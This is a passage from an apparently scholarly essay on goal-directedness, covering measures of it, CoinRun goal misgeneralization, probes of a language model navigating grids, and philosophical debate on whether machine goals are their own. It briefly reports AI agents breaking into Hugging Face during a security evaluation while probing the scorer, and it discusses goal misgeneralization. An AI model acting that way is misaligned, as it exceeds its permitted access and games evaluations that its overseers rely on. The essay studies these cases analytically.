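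We can still sort systems in a weaker way, based on Dennett's point that a real pattern allows a shorter description. Describing the lamp's supposed belief means specifying every flash, so it is no shorter than a list of the flashes, whereas "it wants the cheese" can replace a list of everything a mouse would do in a hundred mazes. McGregor and colleagues agree that some descriptions are more useful than others, but admit that their framework can't yet identify the useful ones. Orseau and colleagues' method can, provided the observer first decides how much weight to give each hypothesis. We can therefore use behaviour to judge how much we gain by treating something as an agent, even though it may not let us divide the world into agents and devices.

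The link between goals and determinism also weakens when we consider a system's limitations. In a simple version of a problem that McGregor and colleagues discuss, a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions, but he can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he misses both. His best policy is to turn with probability one half at each junction, which gives him one chance in four, so for a driver without a memory the goal does single out a random policy. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this will help explain why some descriptions suit a system better than others.

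### No cheese, which cheese and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They remove the cheese from MacDermott's mouse example. Every path then leads to the same result, so we can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. They say the definition is too permissive because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

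This misdescribes the measure, which gives every mouse in the empty maze a score of zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. A zero means the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. The example still raises the problem of the missing goal again, since a prospector who digs where there is no gold would also score zero for getting gold. The score measures what behaviour achieves in a particular environment, so we may have to change the environment to learn what a system's goal is.

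Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is harder to answer. It extends Scheffler's point about rival goals to how finely we describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to claim it for later. They point out that we can always add another condition to a goal, as when a tennis player wants to win in under an hour rather than just win, and that in general we can't tell which version a system is pursuing. The earlier experiments with the candle and the spoiled food did distinguish between some rival goals, but each experiment can distinguish only between the goals that someone thought to test.

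For their third objection, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see which way the other goes, and they may be competing for it. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what the other will do. MacDermott's framework assumes that causes never form a loop, so it can't represent this situation as it stands. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

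This is a serious practical limit, since most animals live among others that respond to them. But a quantity can be hard to calculate and still have a correct value. We could also hold one mouse's habits fixed and treat that mouse as part of the other's surroundings. The score would be accurate while those habits lasted, though we might learn little from it about what would happen once the mice began to adapt to each other.

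### Is a measure subjective if it depends on a model?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They are right that the score depends on a model. We have to choose the outcomes to consider, the utility functions to allow and the environment to test the system in, and different choices can give very different scores.

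The score depends on the observer's choices, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are facts about her. Similarly, anyone who makes MacDermott's choices will find that the mouse scores 0.19 for getting the cheese. A mouse that chose at random would score zero, whatever the observer hoped to find.

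The comparison with speed is limited, however. We can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other if we know how fast the train is moving, but no general rule converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for yellow objects. The mathematics also doesn't determine which score we should measure. So there are objective facts about how well each goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, but there may be no single fact about how goal-directed the mouse is.

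The disagreement is smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They say they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and his colleagues likewise describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so the score depends on that choice.

### Capability, intervention and mechanism

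Some of the remaining problems arise because a single score combines how hard a system tries with how able it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result it is capable of − random result)

If getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as 0, a mouse that chooses at random averages 0.5. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A mouse that always follows its nose, but whose nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because it does as well as its nose allows. MacDermott's measure gives both mice 0.19. The new formula also distinguishes avoidance from pursuit, since a mouse with a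 perfect nose that gets the cheese only 20 per cent of the time scores −0.6.

To use the formula, we need to know the task and how capable the system is of doing it. Everitt and colleagues give their subjects an explicit task and estimate their abilities from their performance on its smaller parts, which would be harder with a wild mouse. In a maze without cheese, the best result is the same as the random one, so the formula involves division by zero and is undefined.

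We can also test a supposed goal by changing the situation and checking whether the goal still predicts what happens. If a mouse ignores a yellow block but follows cheese dyed blue, it wasn't simply after yellow things. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this could separate true goals from ones that fit only in familiar conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer who can design the environments could in principle identify an agent's goal completely, but only if the agent pursues its goal perfectly and keeps doing so in every new environment. These are strong assumptions, and we can't expect a mouse to meet them.

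Two systems may behave alike for different reasons, so it is worth examining their internal workings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a complete account of how a machine's internal states change. They ask whether an observer can consistently interpret those states as beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and the machine's actions as optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs can be false as long as the machine uses them consistently. This test is stricter than predicting behaviour, but probably too strict for animals, because it requires exact calculation rather than rules of thumb.

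Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will help to measure its goal-directedness, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learnt. The program did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted points into two groups, which probably doesn't count as pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that the kind of program they used may explain the failure.

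They make a better argument with the example of a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. The mouse may be after cheese even if nothing inside it represents cheese. As with the frog and the fly, examining the mechanism would show what triggers the behaviour but not which description of the goal is correct.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to simulate many agents together and watch how their behaviour develops, without first deciding what goals the agents have. This could reveal patterns that nobody had thought to look for. But one feature they would look for is persistence, which again raises the question of which disturbances count.

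## Do language models and other trained systems pursue goals?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. This stage does not reward the model for bringing about any outcome. But much of the writing comes from people who wanted something, such as a customer demanding a refund. His next sentence is easier to predict if one can work out what he wants, so this training may favour models that keep track of writers' goals.

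Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely. If the tasks vary enough, no list of fixed responses will cover them, and a model that works out which steps lead to the required result should receive more reward. This is a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, but the goal remains uncertain because two models that act alike during training receive the same reward, even if one pursues the rewarded outcome and the other pursues something that always accompanies it.

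### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that choose actions in an environment) to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

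An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because the coin lies on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. This small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was looking for the coin.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. These agents also contain a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so the two parts had learnt different substitutes for the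 coin.

The same team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although half were of no use.

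More varied training largely prevents these mistakes. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in a level.

Like the jewel beetle on its beer bottle, the CoinRun agents respond to something that used to accompany success. It is less clear that running to the right is a goal. The agents reached the end of levels with many different layouts, so their behaviour is plastic. But an agent that passes through the last wall and keeps running isn't approaching any final state, and the experiment doesn't show that it represented one.

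### A language model finds its way across a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues looked for both goal-directed behaviour and representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a grid made of symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model received the whole current grid, reasoned in writing and chose a direction.

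On grids with no inner walls, every move the agent made was among the best available, compared with two thirds of its moves in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that had learnt only to move right would have done badly on these tests.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key 67 per cent of the time.

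They suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association from training, since keys usually bring progress in games. That is plausible, but the prompt also explained at some length how keys open doors, which may have drawn the model towards the key. Repeating the test with a prompt that never mentions doors would help separate the two explanations.

To look for representations, the team trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute as it works. One probe showed that the activations from just before the model began to reason contain a rough map of the grid. It predicted what was in each square and was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids, though it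 was less accurate about walls.

For each move, the team worked out the best directions on the real grid and the best directions on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate.

| Size of grid | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
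| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

This suggests that the model often goes wrong because it represents the layout incorrectly, while still heading for the goal, like someone who sets out to buy milk but walks to a shop that has closed.

The evidence is weaker than the figure of 57.9 per cent suggests. In open areas two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit the map by luck. At every size, the model's moves also match the real grid at least slightly better than they match the map. If the model acted on exactly this map, one would expect the map to match better. Arghal and colleagues think it didn't because they had to pick a single square for the goal when the activations left several possible. When they allowed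 several candidate squares, the map did better than the real grid, but extra candidates also give any move more chances to count as right.

Another probe tested whether the model's activations contained plans for future moves. Using activations from just after the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

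A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, the team took pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, and copied activations from the model's run on the first grid into its run on the second. If the model uses the copied activations to choose its move, it should make a move that suits the first grid. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts across three layers. Copying all the layers at once did change it, at least when the team copied activations at the places in the text that hold the grid or come just before the answer.

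Copying every layer's activations at the positions that hold the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the map in particular causes the model's moves. The information that guides the model may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or the recovered map may be a by-product. The experiments establish that the model moves toward the goal across many layouts and that its activations carry information about where the goal is, but so far they show only a correlation between the map and the moves.

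### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, so Everitt and colleagues measured the share of its ability that a model uses. They asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to stack blocks in a simulated world.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a single reading was typically wrong by a tenth of the block's height. For a block 10 centimetres tall, the average of n readings has a typical error of

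1/√n centimetres

so one reading is out by about 1 centimetre, and the average of 25 readings by about 0.2.

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then built shorter towers than their measuring ability allowed. In a similar task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

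Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its ability depends on the model and not just on the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it was able to build.

A low score could still have other causes. For example, training may have taught the models to keep their answers short, and skipping measurements would serve that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals they put in the prompt, and they ran their tests in March and April 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the study is more useful for showing how to separate effort from ability than for judging how hard current models try.

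### Do models have consistent preferences?

If a model has aims beyond the task in its prompt, one might expect it to prefer some outcomes to others consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the outcomes half the time.

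They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x and y have averages of 0.9 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.3 and 0.4. The difference between the averages is 0.5 and the square root is also 0.5, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

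Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's preferences between some pairs of outcomes, then used them to predict its preferences between others. The predictions were correct for 92.0 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a mock model that answered at random, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers were not arbitrary. Larger models were generally more consistent, and the largest almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that AI systems are acquiring goals and values of their own.

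A system can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them, just as a film critic can rank films without trying to get any of them made. However, Mazeika and colleagues report some evidence that language models' rankings affect their other behaviour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often chose the option with the highest utility. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so only 36.6 per cent of the time.

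Other researchers doubt that models' preferences are stable. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies in which rewording a political statement sometimes reversed a model's answer. It reports that larger models are generally more consistent, but that one recent study found every model it tested sensitive to paraphrase and to the order of the answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those in their long answers.

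The forced choice may also create some of the preferences it seems to reveal. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that models value lives in some countries more than lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found a ranking of countries when models had to choose, but suggests that this ranking may depend on the lack of a neutral option. Similarly, a person forced to choose between two strangers might always save the one whose name comes first in the alphabet, but this would not show that she cares about alphabetical order.

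Preferences measured by comparing pairs seem to survive rewording better than answers to questionnaires. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that Mazeika's results persist when the questions are reworded or translated into any of seven other languages. Changing the task has a much larger effect. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered either a bare question or the same question while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a rate of two to one in a news article could become about five to one in a video script.

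Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries, for example on how interesting their cultures are, and found that stronger models' answers were no more consistent across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed the most with the task, and Llama 3.1 8B's the least. Asking the question on its own doesn't seem to reveal a model's true opinion either, because all five models then favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than they did on average.

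Because of these shifts, a ranking measured in one setting can be a poor guide to what the model will do in another. Models may still have preferences, though. A rat prefers different routes when it is hungry and when it is thirsty, and a speechwriter picks different examples for different clients.

### Staying on task for hours

Pursuing a goal can take hours and involve many setbacks, unlike answering A or B. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early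 version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon also depends on both ability and persistence, which Everitt and colleagues tried to separate. Still, a long task usually includes errors and dead ends, and a system that lost track of its aim after each one would rarely finish.

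Success on some long tasks does not guarantee persistence on others. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid, so that a model had to explore, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking revisited areas it had already explored and headed for known dead ends. It can also be hard to predict what a system will try to achieve during a long task. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In its August 2026 investigation of the incident, METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

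### The model, the character or the prompt?

When GPT-OSS-20B crosses a grid to a marked square, at least three things might have the goal of reaching it. One is the trained network. Another is the character whose words the network produces, such as a helpful assistant. A third is the prompt together with the software that runs the model.

The prompt sets the goal of reaching that square, much as the dial on a thermostat sets the target temperature, and the same network will translate a recipe if given a different prompt. The software helps make the behaviour persistent by sending the model the instructions and an updated grid before every move, so the model doesn't have to retain the goal between moves. The feedback loop runs through the model and the software together.

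The ability to adopt a goal described in words belongs to the network, even if the particular goal comes from the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the software around it can work out how to reach the goal, and different models behave differently when given the same prompt. Similarly, a bacterium's own machinery determines whether it swims up or down a chemical gradient.

Tendencies that persist when the prompt changes are better evidence of goals in the model itself. The CoinRun agent is the simplest case because it has no prompt and plays no character. If anything has the goal of running to the right, it is the trained network, though its critic assigns high value to the wall. In language models, the attraction to useless keys may be another example, if it comes from training. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by changing its weights. When they retrained Llama 3.1 8B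 to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

A model trained on many people's writing can write in many different voices. Trhlik and colleagues note that asking a model to play a particular person reliably changes the values it expresses. Their own experiment assigned no characters, but a task can imply one. A video blog, for example, needs a first-person presenter. The preferences shifted in orderly ways while the weights stayed the same, as we would expect if the preferences belonged partly to the character. On this reading, the model may have no single set of preferences, because the characters it writes as can prefer different things.

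Once a language model can send emails or run code, the actions of a character it plays have real effects, so the character's goals can be dangerous even if they are pretence. In the same way, an actor playing a poisoner would be dangerous if he poured real poison, whatever he privately wanted. An actor also has aims separate from his character's, and none of these experiments shows that a model does.

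The three readings are compatible, because a system can have several goals that depend on different parts of it. The goal of completing a task in a prompt is best attributed to the whole running system, because the whole system adjusts what it does after a mistake. This leaves open whether a goal set by someone else can be the system's own. A tendency that persists across prompts when the weights stay the same belongs to the model, while one that appears only in a certain role is better attributed to the character.

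Even when we know which entity has the goal, we still face Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of how finely to describe it. GPT-OSS-20B may be trying to reach the square, or only to name the move that a good player would make. On these grids the two nearly always coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did in training.

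## Could an artificial system's goals be its own?

A language model heads for a marked square because someone told it to in a prompt, and it can follow instructions because developers trained it to. Many philosophers would say that its goal therefore comes from people and is not its own. Their argument starts with simple tools such as an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people write it and read it. A computer that uses the encyclopedia to answer typed questions is still a tool, and we gave it the goal of answering correctly. A chess program seems more independent because it tries to beat its user, but we gave it that goal too. On this view, a system's purposes remain extrinsic however much engineers add to it.

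In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes this line of thought in order to attack it. He remarks that it isn't really an argument. The examples show only that some machines have borrowed goals.

### The survival machine

Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by lying unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and she can't count on her descendants to provide them. She could install it somewhere with plenty of sun and water, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there, so she puts it inside a giant robot. Dennett compares the fixed capsule to the strategy of plants and the robot to that of animals.

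Since the sleeper can't give orders, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots on similar missions. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century and turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for another cause.

If artefacts have only borrowed purposes, this robot never really wants or plans anything. But Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, which can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves. If originating as the protector of something else prevents the robot from having goals of its own, the same seems to be true of us. Dennett concludes that our purposes are derived too, and that there is no other kind. One could also conclude that a goal can be derived and still be one's own.

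The best reply to Dennett is that purposes can be derived only from something that already has purposes. The sleeper wanted protection before the robot existed, whereas genes want nothing and natural selection has no foresight, so organisms had nobody to derive their purposes from. Dennett accepts these facts about genes and selection. He answers that selection can still favour a design for one reason and not another without representing the reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm.

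The difference described in the reply is real, but it probably doesn't matter. Parents may have a daughter because they want someone to run the farm. Their plan came before her and explains why she exists, but if she grows up wanting to run the farm, that want is hers. One could object that parents don't design their daughter's wants as engineers design a robot's. But then whether a goal is the system's own depends on how much of it the maker fixed, and the sleeper fixed very little of what her robot is trying to do in its third century.

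In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) raises a different objection to Dennett's comparison. A programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's function, but natural selection acted on our ancestors' hearts, so it can explain the function of a particular heart only if that heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay argues that Dennett has no good way to establish this. Defining hearts by their function would be circular, because function is what Dennett wants to explain. Defining them by shape fails because fish and amphibian hearts differ, and because a malformed heart is still a heart. Defining them by shared descent also fails, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg.

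If this objection succeeds, it threatens every selectionist theory of function, which is a serious drawback to using it to defend the difference between people and machines. Nanay adds that it doesn't show that computers can't think. His test also gives an awkward result for trained systems. The developers of the CoinRun agent wanted it to reach the coin, which explains what it was supposed to do. But they never wanted it to run past the coin to the end of the level, so if that was its goal, the goal didn't come from them.

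### Does training create purposes?

On selectionist theories, a part gets its function from a history in which things persisted because of their effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can supply such a history, giving functions to features of a network and, in some cases, goals to the whole system.

One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After each training image, the training procedure compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Suppose some pattern of activity comes to produce the answer "panda" because it tended to occur when the image showed a panda. Butlin would say the pattern now has the function of producing that answer. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can come from natural selection or from learning by feedback. Shea's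 account doesn't share Garson's requirement of competition within a population, which the training of a single network doesn't obviously meet.

Some restriction is still necessary, because a thing can persist because of its effects without having a function. Boorse's example is a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Naming two processes that create functions excludes the leak but doesn't explain what makes those two special. Butlin's best answer is that both can build up complex adaptations that reliably produce outcomes.

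In Butlin's view, AlexNet has no goal, just as a heart has none. Its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. A system trained by reinforcement learning can. Butlin describes DQN, which learnt to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action, a number called Q. After acting, it corrects its estimate by some fraction of the error

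R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(now) is its estimate for the action it has just taken, and Q(next) is its estimate for the best action now available. The number γ gives later rewards less weight.

In an invented game, a player can either pick up a gem worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door into a room with a chest worth 10. Going through the door earns nothing. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half the error each time.

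| | Estimate for the door | Estimate for the chest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first visit | 0 | 5 |
| After the second visit | 2.25 | 7.5 |

On the second visit, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises from 0 to 2.25, which is already more than the gem is worth. The system will now choose the door because of what it leads to, although going through it has never earned a point.

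Butlin argues that learning of this kind gives a system goals and makes it an agent. The system's outputs must come from a learning process that is sensitive to how they affect later inputs, and that promotes a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. Because the system's history matters as well as its behaviour, a second network that engineers trained simply to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even though it would play in the same way. DQN itself would still be an agent after its training stopped. Butlin accepts that Swampman, who has no history of learning, would not be an agent at first.

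In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their predictions during training don't affect what they read next. Models also trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where their actions affect what they see next, seem to meet his condition.

However, he uses "goal" in an undemanding sense, which he doesn't intend to cover having a goal in mind or to separate goal-directed action from habit. DQN resembles the overtrained rat in that it would keep going through the door after the chest became worthless, until further experience lowered its estimates. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

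Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, but a sheepdog's urge to round up sheep still belongs to the dog, so deliberate selection can evidently produce wants that are an animal's own. A critic can say that engineers choose an artificial system's goal by choosing its reward, but that choice alone doesn't rule out the goal being the system's own. The sheepdog example doesn't show that training is enough to make a goal the system's own, since the dog may own its urge for some further reason, perhaps because it is alive or because it feels the urge.

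If reward sets the standard, the account also has the odd consequence that the CoinRun agent fails when it runs past the coin, even if it was never seeking the coin.

### Interpreting a machine's wants

Interpretationists think a system wants something if attributing that want is part of the best explanation of its behaviour. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. On such a view, whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on who put it there.

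An interpretationist would decide whether a chatbot wants to be helpful or only to produce likely text by asking which aim better explains its behaviour. The two aims usually lead to the same reply, but they can differ when a user is rude, because in ordinary writing a rude question often gets a rude reply. If the chatbot stays patient and answers the question, helpfulness explains its behaviour better. If this holds across many such cases, then on the interpretationist's view the chatbot wants to be helpful, and there is no further question about whether the want is really its own.

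Dennett thinks that the meanings of our thoughts depend on their jobs, just as the meanings of a machine's internal states do, and that when a job is ambiguous, no deeper fact settles what the thought means. Many people find this hard to believe. His example is a vending machine that detects American quarters and ends up in Panama. Standard machines could not distinguish quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If a local drinks company chooses the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

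The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a robot could come to have meanings of its own, but only by learning from its surroundings after its makers had finished with it. His account needs a point at which learning ends and errors begin, and Jerry Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point. Dennett adds that if learning can create meanings within a lifetime, selection should be able to create them over generations.

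Interpretationism makes the question of ownership almost too easy to answer. Someone who wonders whether a machine's goals are its own may already agree that attributing those goals to it predicts its behaviour well. But she doubts that success or failure makes any difference to the machine itself.

### The case from self-maintenance

Defenders of the organisational account have this doubt because a computer program doesn't keep itself in existence. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that when an engineer chooses an agent's reward, the agent's normativity is "borrowed, not generated". Some researchers reward agents for curiosity instead of for a particular result, but Hamidi and Deacon reply that this only swaps one human-designed objective for another.

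Hamidi and Deacon then ask where an animal's standards come from. Its rewards depend on bodily set points, which biologists attribute to evolution. But Hamidi and Deacon, like Mossio and Bich, deny that evolution can be the ultimate source. They think the ultimate source must be a system that produces and maintains itself, such as Deacon's autogen, which can succeed or fail at persisting regardless of what anyone else wants.

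They also claim that the goals of living things often have a form that a single reward can't capture. Suppose a forager can stay hidden and find nothing, or search and find 10 units of food with a 20 per cent risk of being caught. If it can tolerate an average risk of only 10 per cent, it should search half the time. No reward that it maximises on average will make this mixture better than both pure options, because the mixture's value is the average of theirs. Some goals are therefore limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. But an engineer can also program a limit on risk, so this doesn't rule out a machine owning a goal.

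The biologist Johannes Jaeger reaches a stronger conclusion in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an outside agent provides both an algorithm's target and the environment it runs in. He adds that organisms have no division between software and hardware, which computers keep as separate as possible. He also argues that an organism first has to work out what its problems are, while algorithms work on problems that are already well defined.

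The last contrast looks less sharp now that people give language models vague requests and leave them to decide what to do. The separation of software from hardware matters more to whether a model's goals are its own. If one computer fails, an engineer can load the same model onto another, so the model needn't do anything to keep running.

Xabier Barandiaran, who helped propose the three-part definition of a minimal agent, applied it to language models with Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They describe a model such as ChatGPT as a library that talks. They conclude that it lacks individuality, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it, and that it lacks normativity, because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They think it also partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, since it isn't the lasting source of its exchanges with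 the world.

Software that lets a model work for hours without a new prompt weakens their third point, but not the other two. If self-maintenance is what makes a purpose one's own, these arguments are convincing about today's language models, but they don't rule out every possible machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that a conventional artefact gets its purpose from outside, but they deny that this alone separates all organisms from all machines.

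### Robots that earn their keep

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but people supply the electricity and replace the brushes. Some experimental robots do slightly more for themselves. EcoBot-II, built in Bristol in the 2000s, got its power from bacteria that digested dead flies. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University reported robots made of magnetic bars that could attach more bars to themselves. One robot used an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. But neither kind could make its own motors or circuits.

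Suppose the sleeper's robot learns to mine metal and make all its own parts and the tools for making them. It would then have something like closure of constraints. If the capsule fails in 2200 and the sleeper dies, the robot can no longer fulfil the purpose she gave it, but it will still break down if it doesn't find fuel. On the organisational account, its search for fuel can succeed or fail by the robot's own standard. This was also true while she was alive, because a thing can have its own purpose alongside one that someone else gave it. So even on the strictest account, having a maker doesn't by itself prevent a thing from having its own goals.

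### Replicators from random code

A program might come closer to owning its purposes if nobody had designed it. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray filled a computer with evolving programs, but he wrote the first self-copying one himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google tried starting without a self-copying program.

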